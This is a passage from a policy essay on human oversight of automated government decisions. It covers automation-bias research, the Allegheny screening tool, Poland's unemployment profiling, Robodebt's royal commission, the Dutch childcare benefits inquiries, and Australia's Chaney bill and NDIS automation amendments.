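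*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets from the US Army's academy at West Point. The public followed wrong advice in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets' background seems to have protected them against automation bias without making them much more willing to accept good advice. Training reviewers to be sceptical may therefore raise *c* and leave *w* unchanged. The percentages cannot be used directly in the formula because they appear to be shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right.

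### Reviewers at work

Outside the laboratory, results vary widely by setting. Green describes London police who watched a live facial recognition system and judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. He also describes American judges who were free to override pretrial risk scores and often did, mostly by rejecting recommendations to release defendants. Several studies found the judges harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

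Poland's job centres show how little staff disagreement can matter when staff have no way to act on it. In May 2014 the labour ministry introduced a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could get, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. A counsellor interviewed the jobseeker and entered the answers. The questions sounded open, but the computer accepted only fixed answers. There were 22 for the question about the main obstacle to finding work, as the Berlin research institute HIIG reports, and a third of the unemployed ended up in the third profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and the answer options from jobseekers, to stop them manipulating the result.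 Jobseekers therefore could not say that the counsellor had picked the wrong option.

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile, where they had less chance of getting help. Staff doubts were recorded in the government's own evaluation, in which 44 per cent of job centres called the profiling useless in daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that had studied statistics from 100 labour offices, asked for a right to appeal against the profile. The government eventually decided to scrap the system, but this did not help the people staff had already sorted.

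The strongest evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where workers on a child-protection hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that rated each report from 1 to 20, using public records to estimate the risk that a child would later go into care or be the subject of another report. Staff later discovered that a fault had been feeding the tool wrong values, often zeros, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017.

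The workers used the tool but did not follow it blindly. They investigated 71 per cent of the reports in its top band, up from 58 per cent of the reports it would have put there before it was introduced. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the others. The visits supported these choices, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they visited, against 15 per cent of the others in that band.

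They were less successful with scores that were too high. In the top band, a worker who did not want to investigate needed a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated 66 per cent of all reports in the band and 57 per cent of those that the fault had wrongly put there. So they turned down 43 per cent of the mistaken flags, but also nearly a third of the correct ones. Turning down a correct high score was not necessarily a mistake, because the score measured only long-term risk, and workers also had to weigh what the caller had told them, recent investigations and the number of staff available. Using these figures as *c* and *w* would therefore unfairly make the review look harmful for any system with a low error rate. Still, the gap of at least nine points between correct and mistaken flags is modest, and there was no clear sign that workers noticed when lower scores were overestimated.

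Because their study was retrospective, De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test what had helped, but they and the county's staff identified some likely factors. Workers heard the call themselves and had time to open the original records, which showed the family's correct history even when the score was based on incorrect data. They also knew how to read those records because they had made these decisions for years without a score. New recruits who have only worked with the tool might do worse, and nobody has yet shown otherwise. The tool gave no reasons for its score. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to check the records.

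Whatever the exact mixture, these workers had real human authority, unlike HMRC's temporary staff, who did not have the payroll record.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green accepts that people sometimes catch errors, citing the Allegheny study. He objects to lawmakers treating oversight as a safeguard without checking whether it works. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

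Green finds fault with all of these approaches. A limit on solely automated decisions is easy to avoid, since an agency may only need an official who approves everything. Discretion does not help if people use it badly, and he thinks most of the evidence shows they do. The documents that call for meaningful involvement do not define it precisely, but they tend to mention the power to override, an understanding of the algorithm, and attention to all the relevant information. Green argues that each of these either fails to improve decisions or is very hard to achieve. The underlying problem is what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation. An agency adopts a system because it outperforms its staff, and then asks the same staff to notice when the system is wrong.

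Green argues that human-review rules also do harm, because they make bad systems acceptable. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. The court had doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, and answered them by pointing to the judge's discretion. It upheld the sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use the score unless it may change a sentence, in which case the doubts about it matter.

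Oversight rules also shift blame to frontline staff. When Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The formula supports Green here, because even reviewers who caught 80 per cent of such a system's errors would leave about one result in five wrong. The sensible remedy is therefore to fix the system or stop using it. HMRC's claim that it had not used automated decision-making is the kind of defence Green warns against.

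Green proposes replacing individual reviewers as the main safeguard with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify in writing its use of an algorithm for important decisions before using it. Some uses would be off limits. For the rest, how far the agency could rely on the algorithm would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in rigorous, open tests. A reliable system could make decisions that need little discretion largely on its own. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the system is unreliable, people would decide without it. In between, people would decide by default, and the agency could use the algorithm only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

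Under Green's proposal, an agency that planned to have people check the results would also have to show that they could do so. He suggests laboratory tests, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would do the job, and continued monitoring of overrides once the system is in use. The agency would publish its report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. One of his models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

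### Replies to Green

De-Arteaga and colleagues start from similar doubts but draw nearly the opposite lesson from Green's. They note that software faults like Allegheny's are common, though agencies rarely admit to them. A fully automated system would have acted on every wrong score. They conclude that designers should strengthen people's ability to override the software. Green does not want to remove people either, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. He names promising ways to help them, such as having officials record a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's.

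Whether reviewers catch errors also depends on the kind of question. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which no reviewer can look up. Most of the benefit scandals involved past facts that somebody had on record, such as an employer's payroll. Reviewers in such cases need the right document more than they need to outperform an algorithm. Reviewers can also misjudge present facts, as police in London did with facial recognition, but those officers were comparing faces by eye without a separate record to check.

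Researchers who agree with Green that oversight often fails made a similar proposal in The Parliament Magazine. In their experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The researchers want the European Union's AI Act to require tests of whether oversight works. This would keep the legal duty of oversight and address Green's complaint about evidence, without requiring the public approval he also wants.

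Approval has its own weakness, because a board approves the system that an agency describes. In Britain, HMRC did not tell its board that it was dropping the payroll check, and in Australia, the Cabinet papers on Robodebt left out averaging. Publication, as Green proposes, would have made both omissions easier to spot, since tribunal members and welfare lawyers knew how benefits worked and could have asked how the department meant to calculate fortnightly income. It would not have caught a change made after approval unless the agency also had to report what its reviewers did each month and how often they disagreed with the result.

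## What did the inquiries recommend?

The Australian royal commission, led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, concluded in July 2023 that taking people out of Robodebt had been a key factor in the harm. Its recommendations concentrated on making automated systems lawful and open to inspection, and it did not recommend that a person make the decisions again. The Dutch inquiries, which reported between 2020 and 2024, paid more attention to the law that officials applied and to whether anyone could soften it.

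### What Holmes held against the software

Holmes objected partly to the software's rigidity, describing business rules "with no ability to move outside of specific and defined action" (quoted in iTnews). She also objected that debts based on wrong data were "issued with no review", a finding quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*.

She thought automation could improve government services if agencies did it well. In her discussion of automation, she wrote that a trustworthy system needed "human agency at its centre", but she did not use that phrase in any of her recommendations.

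### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

Two of the recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme deal directly with automated decisions. Under 17.1, the federal government "should consider legislative reform" to create a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Where an agency automates decisions, three conditions should hold:

- The people affected should have a clear path to seek review.
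- Departments should state on their websites that they use automated decision-making and explain in plain language how the process works.
- Departments should make business rules and algorithms available so that independent experts can examine them.

Recommendation 17.2 was that the government consider setting up a body, or expanding an existing one, with the power to monitor and audit automated decision-making. The body would examine each system's technical side and whether it was fair, unbiased and easy for clients to use.

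The word "consider" weakens both recommendations, because a government could think about a law, decide against it, and still have done what the commission asked. Holmes was more direct elsewhere, for example in telling the government to repeal a section of the Social Security Act. The three conditions do not depend on the word "consider", so an agency should meet them whether or not Parliament legislates. Without a statute, though, people would probably have no way to make an agency comply.

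The auditors' brief also leaves out lawfulness, although Robodebt's main defect was that it was unlawful. An auditor could have confirmed that the software divided annual income correctly and treated everyone alike without asking whether the Act allowed the division. Holmes did describe a trustworthy system as a lawful one, so a sensible auditor would probably ask. But the proposed body would have no power to switch off a system it found unlawful.

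### Does any recommendation require a person to decide?

None of the commission's recommendations requires a person to decide whether someone owes money, or gives a reviewer the power to override a system's result. Recommendation 17.1 provides for review only after a decision has been made, and Holmes did not specify who should carry it out or what evidence they should see.

Two other recommendations come closer to requiring human review. Recommendation 18.1 would require staff to consider each person's circumstances before they start to recover a debt, although by then the agency has already decided that the debt exists. Recommendation 11.3 would require staff to contact a benefit recipient before they remove a marker of vulnerability from the person's file, and would have the agency remove any feature that lets such markers expire automatically. This is the only place where Holmes replaced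 an automatic step with a human one, but it concerns a note on a file and not a payment.

An agency could therefore comply fully with Recommendation 17.1 while using a system that stops someone's income before any official has looked at the case. It would have to publish the rules, explain them and hear appeals, but its assessors could have no power to change the result.

There is a good argument for Holmes's approach. A rule that a person must make each decision would have allowed Robodebt's manual phase, when officers did the averaging by hand. The averaging method itself was at fault, and lawyers and outside experts were more likely to find the fault than an officer working through a queue of cases.

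Her approach leaves open which decisions need a person at all. In an April 2024 article on the report, Nicola Johnson and Michelle Harradine, lawyers at the Australian firm Hall & Wilcox, called this the most critical question. They noted that an official who has a discretion must exercise it personally, and that governments still had to settle when other decisions need human involvement and how much.

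### Who could have stopped Robodebt?

Most of the commission's other recommendations concern people who might have stopped the scheme earlier. Seventeen deal with legal advice and the government's own lawyers. Holmes wanted departments that take a new proposal to Cabinet to state whether it needs a change in the law. The drafters made such a statement in 2015, but it was wrong. She therefore also wanted departments to attach any legal advice on the point to the papers they circulate, and to say whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal practice, had reviewed the advice and agreed. Ministers would then have received the 2014 warning about averaging. The department could still have truthfully said that the Solicitor had not reviewed it, but ministers would have known to ask why.

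The Robodebt royal commission also recommended that departments' lawyers finalise draft advice within three months or record why they have not. It said their training should cover citing statutes and cases, because the lawyer who defended income averaging in 2017 had cited neither. It also recommended that frontline staff have a say in the design of new programs and a way to report problems that requires managers to respond.

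Officials misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and Holmes proposed three changes that would make it harder to do so again. Department heads and their staff would have a legal duty to use their best endeavours to help an Ombudsman investigation. The Ombudsman would get another power to obtain information, modelled on one the Auditor-General has, and there would be a log of the office's communications with the agency. But the Ombudsman's staff already had the 2014 advice when they published their report, so better access to information would not have been enough.

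Her proposals on the tribunal mostly concern getting its decisions to people who could act on them. Besides publication and alerts to senior officials, she wanted the agency's lawyers trained to give tribunal decisions due regard, and the government to restore the Administrative Review Council, which had lost its funding. She did not propose requiring a department that keeps losing on the same point to either appeal or stop. The department could still accept its losses one at a time, though this would be harder to do unnoticed.

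Holmes recommended that collection normally pause when a person disputes a debt. She also wanted to restore the six-year limit, abolished by Parliament in 2016, on court proceedings to recover social security debts. She saw no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors. The limit would also spare people from answering claims so old that they no longer have their payslips.

Holmes's last proposal was to repeal the section of the Freedom of Information Act that exempts Cabinet documents, so that the government would have to show that withholding each one was in the public interest. In its *Government Response* (2023), the Australian Government called this a closing observation and so counted 56 recommendations, not 57. It rejected the proposal, arguing that Cabinet members must be able to speak frankly in private, and accepted the 56 in full or in principle. It also quoted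 Holmes's doubt that her list would be enough. She wrote that whether something like Robodebt could happen again would "depend on the will of the government of the day".

### Discretion and hardship in the Dutch inquiries

The first Dutch parliamentary inquiry mainly established what had happened and who was responsible. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"; Dutch House of Representatives, 2020), blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax authority. Five days later, two state secretaries told parliament in the *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën en Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (Dutch government, 2020) that many of the parents had never stood a chance.

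The Speaker of the House then asked the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, how the branches of government had together done citizens such serious harm and how to prevent it. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) repeats the first inquiry's finding that officials labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent between 2012 and 2019, and that in 94 per cent of cases they had no clear evidence, had not recorded the reason properly or had not told the parent what it was.

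The Venice Commission thought that officials arguably had too little discretion, and that this was arguably the root cause of the affair. It also noted that the European Court of Human Rights has warned against giving officials too much, since that invites arbitrary decisions. It did not accept that the statute had forced the Benefits division to demand everything back. In 2009 the division had asked the State Advocate, the government's legal adviser, how to treat parents caught up in fraudulent childminding arrangements. The State Advocate advised that the division could arguably set the benefit at zero for the time being and should then let parents show what they had paid and assess each case, but the division chose the stricter reading.

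Parliament had passed a hardship clause with the original Act, but it covered only the effects of the assets test and was of little practical use. A general clause followed only in 2020. The Council for the Judiciary, an administrative body for the Dutch courts, had objected to a general clause because it might cause frequent appeals. The Venice Commission did not accept this as a reason to leave people without one. But it acknowledged that a broad clause can bring a large number of cases and leave judges to make policy, so it proposed that the legislature consider hardship or proportionality clauses tailored to each new law.

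The two kinds of clause can lead to different repayments. For example, the mother who could not document €300 of her childcare costs had to repay €10,000. Under a proportionate rule, she and everyone in her position would owe €273. Under a hardship clause, she would owe €10,000 unless an official decided that her case was bad enough for an exception, and she might have to know to ask for one.

The 2024 Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service had a wider brief, covering fraud policy across the benefits system, and its recommendations went further. The committee wanted the government to ensure that government actions never have disproportionate effects on people, and to rebuild the penalty system so that officials always consider individual circumstances. It also proposed a right to personal contact and the abolition of the benefits system. Its chair, Michiel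 van Nispen, illustrated the blindness in the report's title with a letter telling someone to repay €125,000 in a short time, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision presents*.

These recommendations are more ambitious than Holmes's, but it is harder to tell whether a government has met them. Anyone can check whether a department finalised its legal advice within three months, but "never" is a much harder standard to apply. A right to speak to an official is also of little use if that official cannot change the decision.

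### Risk selection

According to the Venice Commission, the team that investigated childcare providers had assumed that 80 per cent of the parents involved were "bad" and 20 per cent "good". The team made this assumption without any software, and in the best-known case it eventually found no fraud.

On the risk model, the Venice Commission concluded that algorithms had made discriminatory practices systematic. It suggested that agencies keep anonymised copies of the data they train a model on, and perhaps publish them, so that researchers can look for bias later. It also wanted agencies to retrain a model when they find bias. In this case, staff would also have had to correct the old files, which reflected the all-or-nothing rule.

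It also suggested that using nationality in this way fell under the European Union's limits on decisions based solely on automated processing. That is doubtful, because an official examined every file the model selected and formally made the decision. The stronger objection was that it was discriminatory, and discrimination is unlawful whether or not a decision is automated.

The 2024 committee found that agencies had made the harm worse by sharing risk scores they could not substantiate. It recommended a bigger budget for the data protection authority, safeguards for people affected by digital systems, and legal accountability for government discrimination. Neither the committee nor the Venice Commission recommended telling officials why the model had selected the file they were reviewing.

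### The courts

The first inquiry accused the administrative courts of applying the childcare law more ruthlessly than its text required. The Venice Commission was less critical. It noted that the Act did tell parents to repay "the entire amount", and that the general duty to weigh consequences applied only where a statute left room for it, which this Act deliberately did not. But it found that the Council of State had weighed proportionality under European human rights law in other benefits cases from 2014, and could have done so here.

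The opinion's proposals were modest. It recommended giving judges a channel to warn the other branches about laws that repeatedly cause problems, and publishing far more than the roughly 5 per cent of judgments that courts then published. It left open whether the Netherlands should end its constitutional ban on judges testing Acts against the constitution, and expressed doubt that ending the ban would necessarily have prevented the scandal. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2021), a forum on constitutional law, welcomed the opinion for connecting individual justice with proportionality and fundamental rights. *Grinding the Orange Axe* (2021), also on Verfassungsblog, criticised it as evasive and too hesitant about Dutch customs.

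The 2024 committee recommended testing laws against the constitution before and after parliament passes them. It also recommended moving the administrative judges from the Council of State, which both advises on bills and decides appeals, to the ordinary judiciary. For parents, it proposed easier access to subsidised legal aid and higher fees for the lawyers who provide it.

Judges can repeat an agency's legal mistake even when no computer is involved. The Venice Commission cited Norway, where the welfare agency had for years misread European law and stopped or reclaimed benefits from people who travelled to other European countries. Prosecutors and courts, including the Supreme Court, largely relied on the agency's reading, and some people went to prison for fraud they had not committed.

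### Would one country's remedies have worked in the other?

The Australian report calls for lawful design and audit, and the Dutch reports call for humane law, but their recommendations overlap. Thirteen of the Australian recommendations are about treating recipients and staff better, through measures such as plain language, face-to-face help and more social workers. The Dutch recommendations include constitutional tests and stronger data supervision. Both countries also tried to make sure that legal warnings reach senior decision-makers. In 2017 the Dutch tax authority's chief legal adviser wrote a memo about serious problems in the childcare system. Officials left it out of the file, and parliament did not see the full text until December 2020.

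The main difference is the law each country started with. Australia's Act already tied benefits to actual fortnightly income, and the department broke it, so Holmes could recommend little more than following the law. The Dutch division was applying a rule that the highest court had approved. A 2016 audit of lawfulness would probably have cleared the division, and applying the rule more strictly would have made more families repay €10,000.

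A Dutch-style hardship clause would have done little about Robodebt. The software billed one casual worker A$6,793.80 when the worker owed nothing. An official with discretion might have waived the demand out of sympathy, but that would have meant treating the debt as real, when the worker needed someone to check the payslips.

If the Dutch Benefits division had published its model's indicators, as Holmes wanted Australian agencies to do, outsiders could have challenged the use of Dutch citizenship years before the data protection authority found it discriminatory in 2020.

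## Has Australia passed the law the royal commission asked for?

No, Australia still had no general law on automated government decisions by late November 2026, more than three years after the Robodebt royal commission reported. The commission had asked the government only to consider such a law (recommendation 17.1) and a body to audit automated systems (17.2). The government says it is still consulting on a framework. In August 2026, Parliament let the agency that runs disability support automate decisions that call for judgement.

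### Accepted, then consulted on

In November 2023 the government formally accepted both recommendations. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government committed to considering a legal framework, and a new body or a wider role for an existing one. Amanda Rishworth, then minister for social services, was more definite, saying the reforms would ensure that a failure like Robodebt "can never happen again".

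The Attorney-General's Department issued a consultation paper in November 2024 and finished consulting in January 2025. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) noted in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to a Senate committee that May, that the department had released no report or recommendations since. They work at the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. Santow is a former Human Rights Commissioner, and in 2023 the government named him to a board to review future changes to the welfare system.

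In July 2026 the government listed a framework for automated decisions among its AI safety priorities, according to *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care as AI safety priorities* (Carolino, 2026). It put the Attorney-General in charge of the framework. In September a spokesperson for Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said the department was still consulting so that the framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable", according to *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (Kate Chaney MP, 2026).

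The government has moved faster on AI safety. On 10 November 2026 it announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for companies that build the most advanced AI models, as Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes. Those duties would apply to AI developers, not to an agency whose own software calculates debts by dividing annual income by 26.

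### What changed in the meantime

In October 2024 the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members had repeatedly rejected income averaging but could not stop it. The same legislation revived the Administrative Review Council, as Holmes had recommended. The council can examine a problem that affects thousands of cases, but it cannot order an agency to fix it.

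Carney tests these reforms by imagining that the government launches another flawed automated scheme. He asks how people would discover that software was involved, how they could get a decision reviewed, how one person's success would lead to a change for everyone else, and whether the government would necessarily fix a flaw once someone had exposed it. He concludes that people with individual grievances again have adequate ways to get a remedy. He finds the reforms promising in places but untested against systemic harm, and thinks they neglect its causes.

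New disclosure rules are relevant to Carney's question about how people would find out. From 10 December 2026, amendments made to the Privacy Act in 2024 require organisations to explain in their privacy policies how they use computer programs in decisions that could significantly affect people. *When The Machine Decides* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, explains that the rules cover federal agencies as well as larger companies. According to The Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026), a policy must list the kinds of personal information used, the kinds of decisions that programs make alone, and the kinds they substantially inform. Breaches can bring civil penalties.

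This partly meets Holmes's condition that departments disclose automation on their websites. But a privacy policy describes decisions only in general terms. Deanna Amato could have learned from one that Centrelink used software to raise debts, but not how the software had arrived at hers. In 2023 the government had agreed to draft a stronger measure, a right to request meaningful information about how automated decisions are made.

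Two sets of guidance also apply to agencies, but neither is binding for software that follows fixed rules. The Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government, last revised in December 2025, is mandatory and requires agencies to assess the impact of AI tools and name an official who answers for each use. Chaney (2026) points out in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* that the policy does not cover fixed-rule software, which accounts for most automated decisions, including Robodebt's. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide does cover it, but agencies don't have to follow the guide.

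In August, Kate Chaney, the independent MP for the Perth electorate of Curtin, said the government "hasn't put any policy in place" to make another Robodebt less likely (Kate Chaney MP, *Chaney dubious about devil in the AI detail*, 2026). That is too harsh, given the new tribunal and the privacy amendments, but it fairly describes the stage before an agency makes a decision, where the binding rules have hardly changed for the kind of software Robodebt used.

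### Four agencies out of 23

In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) published a review of how open agencies are, based on the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. The Information Publication Scheme, part of freedom of information law, requires agencies to publish information about how they work.

Only four of the 23 disclosed that they used automated decision-making, iTnews reports. Another nine mentioned it without confirming that they used it, and ten did neither. None of the 23 had published a policy or guidelines on its use of the technology, and the four that disclosed their use were unclear about what the software did. The group reportedly included the tax office and Services Australia, Centrelink's parent agency, whose systems affect most Australian households.

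An agency may have the authority to automate decisions without using it, so some of the agencies that did not mention automation may have had nothing to disclose. The article on Chaney's website misses this distinction when it says automated decisions are "being used across at least 23 government agencies", which the OAIC did not find. Still, when an agency's website does not mention automation, readers cannot tell whether the agency has no such system or has failed to disclose it. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Tydd, recommended that every authorised agency disclose its authority, the types of automation it uses and the decisions involved, with examples.

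### The Chaney bill

Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026, and Monique Ryan, another independent, seconded it. Chaney presents it as carrying out recommendations 17.1 and 17.2. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that she also told Parliament the government had accepted recommendations to introduce a framework and establish a monitoring body. That claim overstates what the government had accepted.

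The bill would apply to significant automated action by federal government bodies. An agency would still need a power in another Act to automate, and the bill would set conditions on how it used that power. This outline is from OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a parliamentary tracking page with a machine-written summary that carries a warning about possible errors. Chaney based the bill on her March policy paper, which explains the reasoning in more detail.

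Her paper covers any decision that software makes or materially influences, whether the software uses AI or fixed rules. That would include a computer calculating a Medicare rebate after a doctor's visit, or a tool setting a disabled person's level of support. Duties would increase with the risk. Chaney's examples of high-risk uses are highly complex decisions, decisions with minimal human oversight, and decisions that significantly affect someone's rights, such as cancelling a Centrelink payment. On that list, a payment cancellation would still be high-risk if an agency added an official to approve it, because the effect on the person would be enough.

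OPAX reports that the bill would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with specified exceptions. This would turn the Ombudsman's caution into a rule, but the rule's strength would depend on how widely the exceptions applied.

For high-risk uses, the paper proposes that someone be accountable for the whole system, and that a person be "required to check and permitted to override" each decision. With only the power to override, an official could change any result but might not look at one until the person affected complained. Kate Chaney MP's announcement, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), promises both "mandatory human oversight and override", while OPAX lists only the capability to override. The difference matters to someone living on a benefit because only a compulsory check could catch a mistake before the payment stops. Neither safeguard would guarantee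 that the official had enough time, or the payslip needed to check the decision.

Chaney also wants a quick internal review and an external merits review for high-risk decisions. The external reviewer would need the power to remake the decision by hand, not just order the agency to run the software again. Everyone affected would learn that the agency had used automation and get reasons in plain English. A public register would list the systems, and the Ombudsman would audit them.

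| What Holmes wanted | Rules in place by December 2026 | Chaney's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| A clear path to review | Varies with the Act the agency decides under | Quick internal review, and merits review that can remake the decision, for high-risk uses |
| Websites that disclose and explain automation | Privacy policies that list kinds of decisions | A public register, with notice and reasons for each person |
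| Business rules open to independent experts | No general duty | Details of each system and its test results, with some exceptions |
| A body to monitor and audit systems | Ombudsman investigations, with no special audit scheme | Audits by the Ombudsman |

The exceptions to publication would cover commercial secrets and cases where people could use the details to game the system. Agencies would probably invoke both often, though Chaney says exceptions should be kept to a minimum.

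To show public demand, she cites 761 responses to a survey in her electorate. More than 80 per cent were uncomfortable with government using automated systems to help make decisions, and nearly 80 per cent wanted mandatory legislated rules. People who answer an MP's survey on this subject are likely to care about it more than most, so the figures are weak evidence of what Australians in general think. Comparing the answers is more useful. Nearly 85 per cent wanted to know when an agency had automated a decision about them, but only about 65 per cent supported publishing how each system works. That was the measure closest to what Holmes wanted for independent experts.

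According to OPAX, the bill was introduced and its second reading began on 7 September, and it had not advanced further by late November. The government is preparing its own framework, so it is unlikely to support the bill, and a private member's bill has little chance in the House of Representatives without government votes.

### The NDIS amendments

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for Australians with disability. In 2026 the government introduced a bill to control the scheme's cost, with a part on automation. The Senate passed the bill on 18 August by 28 votes to 12, the House passed it the next day, and it received royal assent on 20 August, according to *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026). The provisions below are from the bill as introduced, so the Act may differ in detail.

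The central term, "evaluative determination", covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind, such as being satisfied of something before acting, when a law requires it. Brennan and colleagues illustrate the term with an imaginary benefit. If the law gives it to everyone listed as a citizen on a certain database, a computer can check the list as well as a person can. But if it goes to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, someone has to weigh each person's prospects, and two careful officials might disagree.

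The bill let the chief executive of the National Disability Insurance Agency arrange for computer programs to make decisions involving discretion under a list of designated provisions. Some of these provisions determine what support a person needs and how much funding they get. The minister could add any other provision of the Act by legislative instrument, which does not require a new bill. To add a provision involving evaluative determinations, the minister only had to be satisfied that doing so was "appropriate". Brennan and colleagues know of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed computers to exercise discretion.

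### What checks remain in the NDIS

The bill left few human checks, and most of them depended on the chief executive. It required the chief executive to write a standard operating procedure for automating evaluative decisions. Brennan and colleagues think this procedure may cover only the objective parts of a decision, which would make the power narrower than the definition suggests. But they object that Parliament cannot disallow the procedure, although it can disallow most delegated legislation, and they argue that the limits belong in the Act.

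The largest loss is internal review, in which a more senior officer has until now reconsidered important NDIS decisions on request. Santow and Sacher explained on the UTS website in June 2026 that the bill removed this review for automated decisions and instead let the chief executive step in at their own discretion. They noted that immigration officials use a similar override only in highly exceptional cases. In any case, a chief executive could look at only a small share of the scheme's decisions.

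Sources describe the change to external review differently. Weisenberger's article says the amendments removed the right of appeal. Brennan and colleagues describe hidden limits on internal and external review, and asked Parliament to guarantee a full merits review wherever a person could have had one against a human decision. Chaney's paper, which relies on press reports, says that under the planned support tools the Administrative Review Tribunal could only send someone back for a new assessment, whose results would go into the same software. A person who won their appeal could therefore receive the same decision again.

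The government said it aimed to provide "high quality, efficient and timely services". Its explanatory memorandum, the document that accompanies a bill, gives examples such as low-value, routine claims that clearly defined criteria can settle. It also argues that a system might automate only part of an action, such as a recommendation, and that human oversight of the final decision would be a suitable safeguard. It justifies the minister's power to add provisions by noting that the agency is still designing some of its systems and cannot yet know what role the software will play.

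Some of this is reasonable, because people wait for NDIS decisions and a computer can pay a clear claim for a small item sooner than a busy official can. But Brennan and colleagues reply that nothing in the bill's text required the human oversight that the memorandum describes. They also note that in each of the memorandum's examples of automated action, the agency rejects a claim, which is where a mistake harms the person most. They would accept automated discretion when it clearly benefits the person affected. Where systems are unfinished, they argue that Parliament should not authorise automation until the government can show that the software works.

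Their main practical worry is I-CAN version 6, a tool the government announced in September 2025 for assessing support needs. Staff interview the disabled person and enter the answers. Under the earlier model they could change the resulting plan, but under the new one, as announced, an assessor who thinks the funding is too low can only ask for another assessment with different inputs. An agency spokesperson denied that this was automated, saying trained assessors would carry out the assessments. The process is automated decision-making by the definitions used here, and the assessors are in much the same position as Arkansas's nurses. In November 2023, when critics called an earlier NDIS system "Roboplanning", Bill Shorten, the minister responsible for the scheme, defended it on the grounds that people stayed involved and could modify the plans by hand.

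### Would a general statute help?

The first argument for a single statute is that the current law is a patchwork. By 2024, Acts of Parliament contained 46 separate provisions that let a computer make decisions, according to the consultation paper that Brennan and colleagues cite. Drafters had added them one at a time, often without safeguards. A general law would set minimum safeguards for all of them and require agencies to assess risks before building a system. Brennan and colleagues complain that agencies now tend to adopt a system first and ask Parliament for authority later.

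The law would also apply before anyone had been hurt. Australia has so far corrected its systems one at a time, after each scandal. The Senate voted to let aged care assessors override their tool only after months of complaints, and in 2025 the Ombudsman found that the employment department had unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' payments. Neither correction would protect people in the NDIS.

However, Robodebt was already illegal. Chaney's paper attributes the failure to identify or fix the illegality to weak independent oversight, but the Ombudsman already had the 2014 legal advice when he published his report. Her bill would have the same office do the auditing. An Ombudsman with a duty to audit against a legal standard might well have pressed harder than one answering complaints, but the office would still need a department willing to act on its findings.

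Parliament can also override a general statute with a later Act. Even if Chaney's bill had been law, a government determined to automate NDIS decisions could have written an exception into its August bill. Ministers would still have had to ask for it openly, which is a modest but real protection, given that officials got averaging past Cabinet in 2015 by not mentioning it.

Chaney concedes that rights of review could burden the government if many people used them, and she would drop them for some low-risk decisions. One of her constituents feared appeals "clogging up the system". Compulsory checks also take staff time and can add errors when a system is already accurate. Her approach largely avoids these problems by requiring checks for decisions that do the most harm when wrong, such as cancelling a payment.

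Checking each case would be the wrong remedy for some systems. Brennan and colleagues cite an audit of the system that Services Australia uses to calculate pensions. The audit estimated that the system underpaid pensioners by A$1.33 billion and overpaid them by A$3.67 billion between July 2021 and June 2024. Officials could not usefully check every fortnightly payment. Testing the system and publishing the results, which Chaney's paper also proposes, would do more.

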